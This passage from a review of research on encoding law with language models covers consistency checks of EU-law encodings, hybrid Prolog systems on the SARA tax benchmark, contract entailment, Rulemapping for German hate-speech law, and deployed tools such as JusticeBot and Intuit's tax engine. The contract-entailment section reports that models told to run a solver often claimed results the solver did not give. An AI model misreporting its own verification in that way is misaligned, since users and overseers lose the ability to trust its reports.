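These studies mostly compared a model's draft with one that people had written. For most laws there is no such version, and Vernie and Grabmair's method does without one. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each encode ten provisions of EU law on subjects such as data protection, consumer contracts and state aid. Each encoding is a tree, with the legal result at the top and conditions joined by "and" or "or" below it. The method then looks for cases that two encodings decide differently:

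1. Match the concepts. The models use different names and levels of detail, so Claude Opus 4.6 groups the parts that mean the same thing. The comparison goes down only as far as both trees share concepts. If one tree distinguishes requests by letter from requests by email and the other doesn't, this detail drops out.

2. Search for a disagreement. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, finds facts on which one encoding says yes and the other no.

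3. Remove the facts that don't matter, leaving a minimal pattern.

4. Exclude that pattern and search again, until no disagreement is left.

5. Turn selected patterns into short stories that a lawyer can judge. Claude Opus 4.6 writes these as well.

For the made-up provision on personal data, let *b* stand for a legal basis, *p* for an expired period and *e* for a request for erasure. The two versions are

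*f*_A = *b* ∧ ¬(*p* ∨ *e*)

*f*_B = *b* ∧ ¬(*p* ∧ *e*)

and they disagree exactly when *b* ∧ (*p* ⊕ *e*) is true, where ⊕ means that one of the two holds but not both. The solver finds two patterns, which are the middle rows of the table above.

The nine models produced 90 encodings, which make 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair set aside 56 pairs that shared too few concepts for a useful comparison. In about half of the other 304, both encodings gave the same answer in every possible case. The rest disagreed on anywhere from one pattern to tens of thousands.

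Vernie and Grabmair found almost no correlation (0.09) between how much two encodings overlap in their concepts and the number of disagreements between them. To measure overlap, they calculated the share of each encoding's tree that the comparison covers and took the geometric mean of the two shares.

In the made-up provision, the comparison covers all five parts of version A's tree and five of the seven in version B's. The other two parts of version B specify how to make a request. The combined figure is √(1 × 5/7), or about 0.85, yet the versions disagree in half of the cases where there is a legal basis. Matching shows which concepts two encodings share, but a single "and" in place of an "or" can change the result in many cases. Graus's wind turbine model, which has the right structure but produces the wrong outcomes, is probably another example.

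Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings differed from the others in 71 per cent of its pairs, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5's encodings differed in 32 per cent. Qwen's lower rate does not show that its encodings were more accurate, since the encoding that differs from the rest may be the correct one.

### Disagreements that lawyers share

Vernie and Grabmair reduced the patterns to 148 stories. One concerns article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race. An exception covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from people's faces, and nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired data.

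Four encodings treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right and allowed this system. Four others also required the data to be lawfully acquired, and they prohibited it. Commentators disagree about the same clause. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, argues that the wording supports a narrower reading.

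This is an impressive find for a method that starts without a correct answer, because it leads a lawyer directly to an open question. But Vernie and Grabmair picked the example from 148 stories and do not say how many of the others match a known controversy. The even split is also not evidence for either reading.

Another disagreement came from a mistake. EU law protects consumers against unfair contract terms that they did not individually negotiate, and a business that says a standard term was negotiated has to prove it. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 turned this rule about proof into an extra condition that the consumer has to meet. Comparison with two other models exposed the error because neither had made it. However, Kimi and one of those models shared another mistake, which comparing their encodings could not reveal. Both encodings treated a term as not negotiated only if the business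 wrote it in advance, whereas the directive gives this as one situation among others.

The number of disagreements is hard to interpret for two reasons. The experiment measured whether Claude matched the concepts consistently, but not whether it matched them correctly. The models also received each article alone, without the guidelines and court decisions a lawyer would consult, so some disagreements might disappear with more context.

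### The cost of checking

The experiment used about five million tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), which costs little. The 148 stories cover ten articles of law, and a lawyer who spent ten minutes on each story would need about 25 hours to read them. Drafting has become cheap enough to do nine times, and most of the remaining work is choosing between interpretations and checking unusual cases.

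Language models can do some of the checking, but they miss important errors. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had one model encode articles of the EU's data protection law and four others score the results. People then reviewed 120 of the 400 encodings that had passed and found that some were logically sound but legally wrong. In one, a company had hired a medical provider to examine its workers. The law lets health professionals process medical data for this purpose, but the encoding applied the exception to the whole programme, which also allowed the company's personnel department to use the workers' anxiety scores.

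*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model writes code along with plain if-then rules that legal experts can read, and the experts review those rules.

Amendments make encoding law more work, partly because the relevant text may be somewhere unexpected. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) encoded by hand the Korean law that defines small and medium-sized firms. A 2014 amendment let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. This provision, now expired, is in an addendum that the official text of the decree still includes. Bae compared the encoding's results with the status that listed firms had reported each year. Adding the addendum and a rule that a firm gets the usual grace period only once raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86 per cent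 to 89–90 per cent.

The addendum is also unclear about whether, after March 2018, a firm that was still too large received the usual three-year grace period or lost its status at once, and Bae found no official answer. The two readings give different results for 189 of the annual reports, and in 130 of these the firm's own statement fits the stricter reading. This is good evidence of how firms understood the law, though a court could still decide that most of them were wrong.

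### What automatic tests can establish

Supporters of automation can reply that computers will do the testing too. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that runs a Catala program, records which conditions decided the result, and finds new inputs that would make the program follow a different path. On programs for real French and American laws, it generated hundreds of thousands of test cases in less than seven hours of computing time. Such tests can find situations where a program crashes, has no answer or applies two conflicting rules. After an amendment, an agency could compare the old and new versions of the program and have a lawyer read only the kinds of cases whose result has changed.

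Testing whether a result is legally correct requires an expected answer. For example, a program can easily generate the case of a hospital whose retention period for records has expired, and report that one version of the rules requires deleting the records while another requires keeping them. But it cannot determine which result is right if the legal text supports both. If a language model supplies the expected answer, it has to choose a reading of the text, perhaps the same one it used to write the rules. The rules may then pass every test because the tests contain the same mistake.

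Bae makes the same criticism of researchers who grade encoded laws against their own reading. Bae also cites a study in which legally trained coders encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

Automatic tests become much more useful once someone with authority has chosen a reading. For example, if a court held that either ground is enough to require deletion, version B would fail two of the four tests in the table, and a language model could correct it in seconds.

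## Hybrid systems compared with language models alone, 2020–2026

Writing legal rules for a computer is worthwhile only if a system that uses them does better than a language model working directly from the text of the law. Tax law suits this comparison because most questions have an exact answer. The best-known test is SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, which Nils Holzenberger, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme published in 2020. It contains nine sections of the US federal tax code, edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, and 376 invented cases. The task is to answer a yes-or-no question in 276 of the cases and to calculate how much tax someone owes in the other 100.

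In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, the year she married Bob. Bob had no income, and they file separate returns. Alice can subtract a $3,000 standard deduction and two $2,000 exemptions, one for herself and one for Bob, which leaves $32,212. She owes 15 per cent of the first $18,450 and 28 per cent of the rest, or $6,621 in all. The arithmetic is easy, but a reader has to notice that Alice gets an exemption for Bob because he had no income and they file separately.

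SARA also includes a Prolog version of every statute and case, written by hand. In simplified notation, Alice's case begins like this:

```
marriage(m)   agent(m, alice)   agent(m, bob)      start(m, 2017-02-03)
income(i)     agent(i, alice)   amount(i, 39212)   start(i, 2017-12-31)
```

A solver gets every case right when both the rules and the facts are in this form, because the official answers come from the same Prolog code.

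### Three ways to calculate the tax

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compared three methods on the 100 calculations. In the first, a model read the statutes and the case and answered directly. In the second, it translated both into a Prolog program, which a solver ran. In the third, it translated only the facts of the case, and the solver applied a hand-written Prolog version of the statutes. For the third method, the model also saw hand-written translations of the five most similar cases, which another model had picked from the remaining 99.

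An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. If a program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the researchers counted the case as unanswered. They also tried running a method twice and accepting an answer only if both runs agreed.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, direct, two runs | 73 | 9 | 18 | $218.64 |
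| GPT-5 writes the whole program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, hand-written statutes and similar cases | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, two runs | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3 writes the whole program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-written statutes and similar cases | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| The same, two runs | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |

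With the hand-written statutes and similar cases, GPT-5 gave ten more right answers and fifteen fewer wrong ones. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, improved far more, from 48 right answers to 87, about the same as GPT-5.

Having the model write the whole program raised o3's score from 56 to 75 but lowered GPT-5's from 76 to 53, mainly because 34 of GPT-5's programs produced no usable answer. GPT-5 therefore needed the experts' statutes and examples as well as the solver to achieve the best system's results.

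Much of the reduction in wrong answers could have come from abstaining. GPT-5 made nine mistakes when it answered each case directly twice and kept only the matching answers, the same number as with the hand-written statutes. But it left eighteen cases unanswered, compared with five when it used the statutes, so the experts' work mainly increased the number of right answers.

Jurayj and colleagues do not report how long the hand translation took, and they warn that results with and without it are not directly comparable. The hybrid also used the same encoding of the statutes that determined the official answers, an advantage it would not have in practice. This probably matters little in SARA, whose creators removed the ambiguities, but it could matter a great deal in ordinary law, where Vernie and Grabmair found that encodings of the same provision often disagree.

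### What a mistake costs

The last column of the table estimates what it would cost to rely on each system. Let *y* be the tax somebody owes and *ŷ* the system's answer. The cost of a case is

- *ŷ* − *y*, if the answer is too high;
- 0.2 × (*y* − *ŷ*), if the answer is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10 per cent of *y*;
- $270, if the system gives no answer;
- nothing in all other cases.

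The 20 per cent is an American penalty for substantially understating one's tax, and $270 is the average American's spending on filing, according to the tax authority. Suppose a taxpayer owes $20,000. If the system calculates $23,000, she overpays by $3,000, and the formula counts the full $3,000 as a cost. If it calculates $12,000, she underpays by $8,000, and the formula counts a penalty of $1,600. If the system's figure were too low by $5,000 or less, the formula would count no cost.

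The lowest cost, $15.78, would save the average taxpayer more than 90 per cent. Jurayj and colleagues attribute this figure to two agreeing runs in their text, but their results table lists it for a single run and lists $29.28 for two. The table must be right, because ten refusals at $270 each would alone add $27 to the average cost of 100 cases, which is more than $15.78.

By the same calculation, a second run was worthwhile for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5. In the single run, GPT-5's five refusals cost $1,350, which leaves $228 for its nine wrong answers. The second run removed three wrong answers that had cost nothing and added five refusals. For GPT-4.1, the second run reduced the total cost of wrong answers from about $23,400 to $228, a saving much larger than the cost of the extra refusals.

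These averages depend heavily on a few cases. A program that always answered "$0" would cost $16,227 per case, which at a 20 per cent penalty implies an average tax bill of over $80,000. SARA's invented taxpayers are so much richer than the average American, who spends $270 on filing, that a single large mistake can dominate the average. The $299 average for GPT-5's direct answers has a margin of error of $288, so the numbers of right and wrong answers are a better guide.

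### Newer models on the same cases

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve older and newer models on SARA, both when they answered directly and when they used the same hand-written statutes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the models.

| Model | Calculations, direct | Calculations, Prolog | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, Prolog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
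| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 87.5 | 94.9 | 86.8 |

Prolog raised GPT-4o's score on the calculations by 72 points but raised the three newer models' scores by only 1 to 15 points. On the yes-or-no questions, all twelve models did better without it. These results are roughly what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

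On the yes-or-no questions, using Prolog lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy mainly when the question involved only concepts, such as whether somebody was a dependent. On these questions it scored 92 per cent directly and 80 per cent with Prolog, compared with 99 and 98 per cent on questions that involved amounts of money. To use the statutes in Prolog, a model has to describe a family in a fixed vocabulary of events and roles. The "agent" is the payer in a record of a payment but the child in a record of a son, where the parent is the "patient". A model could interpret the family relationships correctly and still get the wrong answer by swapping these roles.

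Some of the direct scores may reflect memory of SARA. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked the models to pick SARA's original wording from close paraphrases. After a correction for chance, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90 per cent and GPT-4o less than 30. The researchers then changed the numbers in both the statutes and the cases. Average accuracy on the calculations across the twelve models fell from 58 to 50 per cent for direct answers and from 83 to 80 per cent with Prolog. This suggests that the hybrid is more robust, but not every model showed the difference. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by eight points without Prolog and seven with it.

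How a model is set up can matter more than whether it uses a solver. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) had GPT-5.2 answer 91 of SARA's calculations without reasoning step by step. The model came within 10 per cent of the right amount in only 30 per cent of cases, although it got 73 per cent exactly right with reasoning in the other study. Comparing a hybrid with a model in that setting would greatly overstate the hybrid's advantage.

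Sadowski and Chudziak also tested whether models abstain when they should. They added a contradiction to a case, for example by stating that Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models still gave the original answer 63 to 76 per cent of the time. The same models detected 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions when asked only whether the facts were consistent. Using this check to block answers reduced accuracy on sound cases by at most about five points. The check can therefore make a system much more cautious without a solver or any hand-written law.

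### When models write all the rules themselves

A hybrid would need far less expert labour if the model could write the statutes in Prolog too. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 35 of SARA's hardest calculations. GPT-5.1 got 16 per cent right when answering directly and 44 per cent when writing a program, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 41 per cent to 22. With so few cases, these figures could easily be off by 15 points, but they give no general reason to prefer programs.

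On another task, calculating airline baggage fees, o3 got 38 per cent of the hard cases right when it answered directly and 19 per cent when it wrote a program without seeing examples. After seeing example programs, it got 91 per cent. On the tax cases, however, examples lowered its score from 44 to 15. Baggage cases may all need much the same calculation, so a good example supplies most of the program, whereas tax cases draw on different parts of the statute.

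The researchers looked at tax calculations that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. When the models were given no examples, about half of the errors were wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status, and about a third were wrong rules. A solver cannot correct either kind, because it calculates the tax from the facts and rules it is given.

A more recent system did much better by starting from tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had language models turn the forms and their instructions into programs, and used symbolic checks to make sure that each piece of code matched a part of the form and did the calculation described there. The system completed all 51 test returns without a mistake in any box, while the most advanced model alone was 66 per cent accurate. This result from October 2026 is the best evidence that hybrids can still beat strong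 models by a wide margin. The task was a favourable one, however, because experts at the tax authority had already interpreted the statute and broken it into numbered boxes.

### Contracts and strict logic

Contracts leave much more unsaid than tax forms do. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models a passage from a real confidentiality agreement and a statement about it. The models had to decide whether the passage entailed the statement, contradicted it or did neither (labelled "neutral").

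The existing answers reflected how people would normally read a contract, so the researchers relabelled 400 examples by the standards of logic. If *P* is the passage and *H* the statement, then *P* entails *H* when "*P* and not *H*" is impossible, and contradicts *H* when "*P* and *H*" is impossible. For example, one agreement lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Most readers would probably conclude that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Under the new standard the answer is neutral, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

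This changed 109 of the 400 labels, and 89 of the changes were to neutral. The researchers then added examples with slightly altered statements and compared three main methods. In the first, the model answered from a simple prompt. In the second, it translated the passage and the statement into logical formulas, which a solver called Z3 then tested. In the third, it wrote the formulas and determined what followed from them without the solver. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

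| Model | Simple prompt | Formulas, solver decides | Formulas, model decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 45.3 | 64.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 48.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 42.1 | 58.6 |

The solver beat the simple prompt only with Claude, partly because the other models wrote formulas that would not run, even after three attempts at repair. These failures counted as wrong answers and occurred in 6 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's examples and 29 per cent of Llama's. But even without these failures, DeepSeek's accuracy with the solver was about 59 per cent, nine points below its score with a simple prompt.

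Relabelling should have helped the solver, because the new labels use the solver's definition of entailment. Many of its neutral answers would have been wrong under the old labels. The solver still did worse than the language model alone for four of the five models, which is strong evidence that the translation was poor. The instructions may have contributed, because the models were instructed to write the background assumptions of contract law as formulas, while the labels were based only on assumptions that the passage supported. People also found the standard hard to apply. Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the examples, about the same as Claude's best score.

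Letting the model judge its own formulas gave the best score for three of the five models, but it removed the main reason for using logic. The researchers had told the models to run the solver, but the models often reported that a statement followed from the formulas when actually running the solver gave "neutral". The misreporting rate ranged from 15 per cent for gpt-oss-120b to over 50 per cent for Qwen (29 per cent excluding formulas that would not run). A lawyer who saw the formulas with the verdict would naturally assume that the formulas proved it.

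Claude's two scores with formulas may be closer than they look, or their order may even be reversed. Wang and colleagues list the solver's mistakes with Claude's formulas by type, and these add up to only 12 per cent of the examples, but an accuracy of 74.5 per cent implies mistakes on 25.5 per cent.

### Rulemapping and hate speech

A hybrid can also leave the vague questions to a language model and use explicit rules only to combine the answers. The Liverpool group's system for human rights cases worked this way with text classifiers. Rulemapping, a German method, does it with diagrams that lawyers can draw without learning a programming language. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, applied it to section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred. Its main part looks like this:

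```
punishable  IF  ( incites_hatred  OR  calls_for_violence )
            AND  suited_to_disturb_public_peace
            AND  ( protected_group  OR  section_of_population
                   OR  individual_attacked_as_member )
```

For each condition, a language model reads the post and a short summary of the relevant commentary and court decisions, and answers yes or no. Ordinary logic then derives the result from these answers. One test post uses a slang word for ethnic Germans and says they deserve to be wiped out. It calls for violence against a protected group, but according to the commentary von Cossel follows, an attack on the majority is not suited to disturb the public peace. That single "no" means the post is not punishable under this provision.

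A legal researcher who had built such models before, but did not specialise in this offence, spent about three hours reading the law and drawing the diagram. Refining it on about 50 other posts took another four to five hours. This is little time for a working model of a difficult provision, though it covers only one offence.

Von Cossel compared the diagram with a language model used alone, with two different prompts. The first prompt contained the same legal material as text, explained how the conditions combine and told the model to go through them in order. The second only asked whether the post was punishable. The test used 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. The table gives precision, the percentage of flagged posts that the annotators had judged punishable, followed by recall, the percentage of punishable posts that the system flagged.

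| Model | Diagram | Same law as text | Short prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 86 / 89 | 49 / 69 | 35 / 89 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 84 | 34 / 99 | 37 / 91 |
| o1 | 80 / 82 | 36 / 100 | 34 / 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48 / 91 | 37 / 93 | 28 / 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75 / 50 | 37 / 94 | 34 / 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 73 / 14 | 29 / 100 | 33 / 97 |

Without the diagram, models flagged far too many posts, often ones about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection covers. The long prompt contained the same legal knowledge but did not fix this, so the gain must come largely from asking about each condition separately and making the verdict follow from the answers.

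Requiring all three main conditions to be met reduces false alarms. Suppose a post is nasty but legal, and the model wrongly finds each condition met 40 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the model will wrongly flag only 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, of such posts. However, it will also miss more punishable posts, because each must now pass three tests. A model that recognises each condition 95 per cent of the time will find 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, of the punishable posts. A model that finds the conditions met much less often will miss most of them, as GPT-5 mini did.

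Rulemapping worked well with three of the six models, but there are reasons to think the test favoured it. The annotators answered questions about each post's legal elements, and a fixed formula combined their answers to determine whether the post was punishable, much as the diagram does. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the Rulemapping Group. A legal expert separately labelled 102 posts, of which only nine were punishable. GPT-4o with the diagram found eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five other posts. With the long prompt, it found all nine but wrongly flagged 22. This result also favours the diagram, but nine punishable posts are too few to measure the gain.

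### Machina Pauliana

The conditions in Dutch insolvency law depend more on evidence. When a company goes bankrupt, article 42 of the Bankruptcy Act lets the person who winds it up cancel certain earlier transactions that harmed the creditors. Suppose a director buys the company car months before the bankruptcy and "pays" by writing off a loan he says he made to the company. He has recovered his whole claim, and the other creditors are left with less. In outline, the rule is:

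```
can_cancel  IF  legal_act  AND  voluntary  AND  harmed_creditors
            AND  debtor_knew_or_should_have_known
            AND  ( company_got_nothing_in_return
                   OR  other_party_knew_or_should_have_known )
```

For some transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge unless somebody disproves it.

Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, wrote the rules by hand in Catala, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models extract the dates and simple facts, then decide whether the act was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors and who knew what. For these three questions, the system can search 846 Dutch judgments for precedents. The researchers do not say how many hours they spent writing the rules. One of them also labelled 100 judgments by hand to test the search component.

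The system reached the court's verdict in six or seven of ten cases, depending on the model and the number of precedents. Coin flips would get seven or more right about one time in six. Most of the cases came from a law journal that chooses them for their legal interest, so they are harder than usual. The experiment did not test a language model without the rules, so it cannot show whether the rules helped.

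The models were fairly good at deciding whether an act was voluntary but poor at deciding who knew about the harm, where their F-scores were at most 0.25. Adding precedents hardly changed the scores. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions.

Another case involved a transaction in 2005 and a bankruptcy in 2009. Mistral's model wrote that they were less than a year apart, but the Catala program compared the dates and correctly did not presume knowledge. The system's final verdict was still wrong, although the program's calculations were all correct. The court had accepted that the debtor knew because nobody had sufficiently disputed it, which was hard to infer from the description the system received.

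### When explicit structure helps

Hybrid systems improve most clearly on language models alone when many conditions interact and their meaning is already settled. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, tested a hybrid system on four commercial contracts. It uses a language model once to turn a contract into executable rules. A small model then picks the relevant rules for each transaction, and a solver applies them. The system got 99.5 per cent of 400 simulated transactions right, compared with 58 to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which read the whole contract each time.

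On an energy contract that needed only a formula, GPT-5.2 and Claude did as well as the hybrid. On a transport contract with 76 possible branches, the best model scored 46 per cent and the hybrid 98. The models almost never got the arithmetic wrong. Most of their mistakes came from using the wrong condition or value, such as the rate for a different weight class. Sójka and Kowalczyk work for the company that sells the system, and the contracts are confidential, but the tax results fit their explanation that a solver helps mainly by keeping track of which rule applies, and less by doing the arithmetic.

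A language model also has to use the rule it is given. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) reports tests in which researchers deleted, replaced or reversed the rule a model was supposed to apply. Across five models and 20 areas of regulation, many correct verdicts hardly changed. The rule had much more effect when it alone decided the outcome, so the models were not simply ignoring it. But a benefits office that changes a seven-day limit to ten days needs the new limit to apply in every case. A solver guarantees this once someone has edited the line that sets the limit.

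Translating a case into a formal structure loses information when the facts do not fit the system's vocabulary or the law depends on things left unstated. This happened with the confidentiality agreements, the debtor's knowledge and SARA's questions about dependents. In each, a person could draw on the whole story, but the solver had only the facts or formulas that the language model passed on. More expert work might help by adding missing concepts, but a better solver would not, because the existing one had already applied its input correctly.

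Most of these comparisons used models that have since been replaced, so their findings may overstate what a hybrid would add today. The main SARA experiment used GPT-5 and older models, and Rulemapping's best results came from Mistral Large, GPT-4o and o1. On Simpson and colleagues' eligibility problems, a solver running rules drafted by a language model matched the expected answer in all 225 scenarios, but by April 2026 the strongest models were making almost no mistakes on the spacecraft law without the solver. Hybrids should improve too, because newer models should write better formulas. None of the SARA studies let a model choose when to write a program and when to reason in words, though this approach would probably have suited a test that mixes tax calculations with questions about families.

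## Legal systems in use, 2018–2026

Most of the hybrids in these comparisons were research prototypes. Those that serve the public tend to be simpler, and in the best-documented examples people still write the legal rules by hand.

### Reporting fraud to the Dutch police

Buyers in the Netherlands can use a web form to report to the police that they paid an online seller and received nothing. The police and Utrecht University built a program that helps people fill in the form. This is the fraud tool that Prakken counts as a successful hybrid. Its developers were publishing on it by 2018, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* lists September 2019 as the start of its use.

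Suppose a man writes that he paid €80 for a phone that never came. The program looks for fixed patterns of characters, known as regular expressions, and picks out two facts: he paid, and he received nothing. It asks him to confirm them. It then builds arguments for and against fraud. In Prakken's example, failure to deliver counts in favour, while a well-known quality mark on the web shop counts against. A much simplified version would be:

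```
may_be_fraud  IF  paid  AND  not_delivered  AND NOT  trusted_shop
trusted_shop  IF  shop_has_known_quality_mark
```

Some of the real rules come from legislation and case law. Police experts supplied others, which settle how to interpret the law.

The program also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Daphne Odekerken, who worked out the method for a doctorate at Utrecht, describes it in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024). A conclusion is stable if nothing the user could still add would change it. If *K* is the set of facts known so far, a conclusion *c* is stable when

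status(*c*, *K*′) = status(*c*, *K*) for every *K*′ ⊇ *K* that further answers could produce

Under the two rules above, a buyer who hasn't paid cannot have a case whatever else he says, so the program doesn't need to ask about the quality mark. If he has paid and received nothing, the mark could still change the result, so the program asks about it. The conversation ends once all seven topics it covers are stable. According to the Algorithm Register, the program can explain which legal rules led to a question and why it left out another question. Van Eck had found such explanations hard to get from two other Dutch government systems.

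Prakken thinks the program avoided the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because it leaves the facts to the police. Other features of the task probably helped as much. The program deals with one kind of fraud and mostly needs facts that a buyer knows. The police can decide which complaints are worth their time, so their experts did not have to guess how a court would read every term. Mistakes are also fairly harmless, since the user can ignore the advice and the police process every report regardless. Acquiring the knowledge took little labour from the start, and learned methods did little to reduce it.

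The police receive tens of thousands of these complaints a year. They expect more complete reports and fewer follow-up questions, but say the form may take slightly longer to fill in. TNO, an independent research institute, checked whether people could understand and use the program, and the police followed its recommendations on language and design. The register has no figures for how often the advice is right or how much time it saves.

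### JusticeBot

A program for tenants and landlords in Quebec covers much more law. Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023), in *JusticeBot*, describe how legal experts built it with the province's housing tribunal. One of its pathways follows an article of the Civil Code on ending a lease:

```
may_end_lease  IF  more_than_three_weeks_late
may_end_lease  IF  frequently_late  AND  serious_injury_to_landlord
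```

"Frequently late" is open-textured, and JusticeBot leaves the decision to the user, as the British Nationality Act program did with its vague terms, but it also shows up to five cases in which a judge found that the term applied and up to five in which a judge found that it did not. A landlord can read that seven late payments in twelve months were enough and that two late payments in three months were not. The landlord then guesses how a judge would see the present case, and the program follows the pathway from there. At the end it shows what judges did in similar cases, which may differ from what the rule suggests. For example, some judges ordered the tenant to pay on the first of each month instead of ending the lease.

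Experts build a pathway by reading decisions and working out the steps that judges take, which may not be in the statute. In disputes over bedbugs, for example, judges ask whether the landlord acted quickly and whether the tenant cooperated. The experts write each step as a plain question with an explanation, then summarise cases that illustrate it. A learned search program finds the 100 cases with sentences most similar to the question. The experts found it useful, though Westermann and Benyekhlef had not yet measured its effect. The tribunal also let them reuse explanations from its website, much as Weightmans' guide had helped the ANGELIC team. The finished program contained 127 questions and 146 legal conclusions.

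People used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times between its launch in July 2021 and May 2023, or about 11,000 times a year. By comparison, the tribunal received 930,000 phone calls in 2021–2022. Almost 90 per cent of JusticeBot's users came from the tribunal's website. In a survey, 89 per cent of respondents said they would recommend it, but only 35 people answered.

When the program asked about their problem, 52 per cent of both tenants and landlords chose "Other". Some may have overlooked the right pathway, but for many there probably wasn't one. A laboratory test on problems that the program covers could not have revealed this. It is also an example of the bottleneck in a working service, because the experts had already written 127 questions and more than half the visitors still found nothing for them. A language model could at least respond to these visitors, which is an advantage if its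 answers are good enough.

### Language models as an interface

Danish researchers want to keep explicit legal rules and let people ask about them in their own words. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* describes rule graphs already used in Danish public case-management systems. The graphs record which steps must come before others and which create obligations. In an example about study grants for disabled students, if a student neither replies to a request for medical information nor asks for more time, the agency decides on the information it has, which often means a rejection. To learn this, a student would have to read to page 14 of a 21-page guideline. The chatbot meant to explain such rules is still a prototype, which its developers demonstrated on old Covid-19 guidance.

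Tax software uses a similar division of labour. Intuit, the American company behind TurboTax, processed 44 million returns for the 2023 tax year. *Intuit Tax Knowledge Engine* (Yu, McCluskey and Mukherjee, 2020) describes the company's calculation rules before it used language models to explain them. Tax experts write the rules as a graph of tens of thousands of connected calculations. A second graph determines which questions are still necessary. If a benefit is only for Californians aged 18 or over, the program doesn't ask a 16-year-old where she lives. Intuit reports that moving from ordinary program code to graphs that tax experts could edit themselves made some of the work up to seven times faster. The figure covers only some of the rules, but it suggests that better tools for experts can reduce the labour of encoding even without a language model.

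Intuit added the language model later. In the talk *How Intuit uses LLMs to explain taxes to millions of taxpayers* (AI Engineer, 2025), the Intuit engineer Jaspreet Singh said that the tax engine calculates every number and Anthropic's Claude only puts the result into words. Other programs check Claude's text for invented amounts before the taxpayer sees it. This check should catch an answer that changes $11,235 to $11,100, though Singh gave no detection rate. It might miss a wrong explanation of a correct amount.

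Intuit's tax analysts write the instructions for the model and judge its first answers by hand. Another language model then judges small changes, using the analysts' verdicts as a guide, and the analysts return for each new tax year. Even switching from one Claude model to the next required a lot of testing. The company therefore maintains its hand-written rules and employs experts to supervise the explanations.

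### Did language models shorten the yearly update?

The best first-hand evidence comes from Intuit's work on the American tax law of 2025 known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, which was over 900 pages long. The company had to start before the tax authority had published any forms. Joy Shaw, its director of tax, told VentureBeat how the work differed from 2017, when the team spent months on another major tax law without AI.

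The team used ChatGPT and other general models to summarise the House and Senate versions, reconcile them and pick out the provisions that mattered to TurboTax customers. This took hours instead of weeks. Claude then helped translate the provisions into Intuit's private programming language and find which existing rules they affected. Shaw said this sped up development but gave no figure. A new testing tool showed developers which code had caused a wrong result, whereas the old one had only reported that a test had failed.

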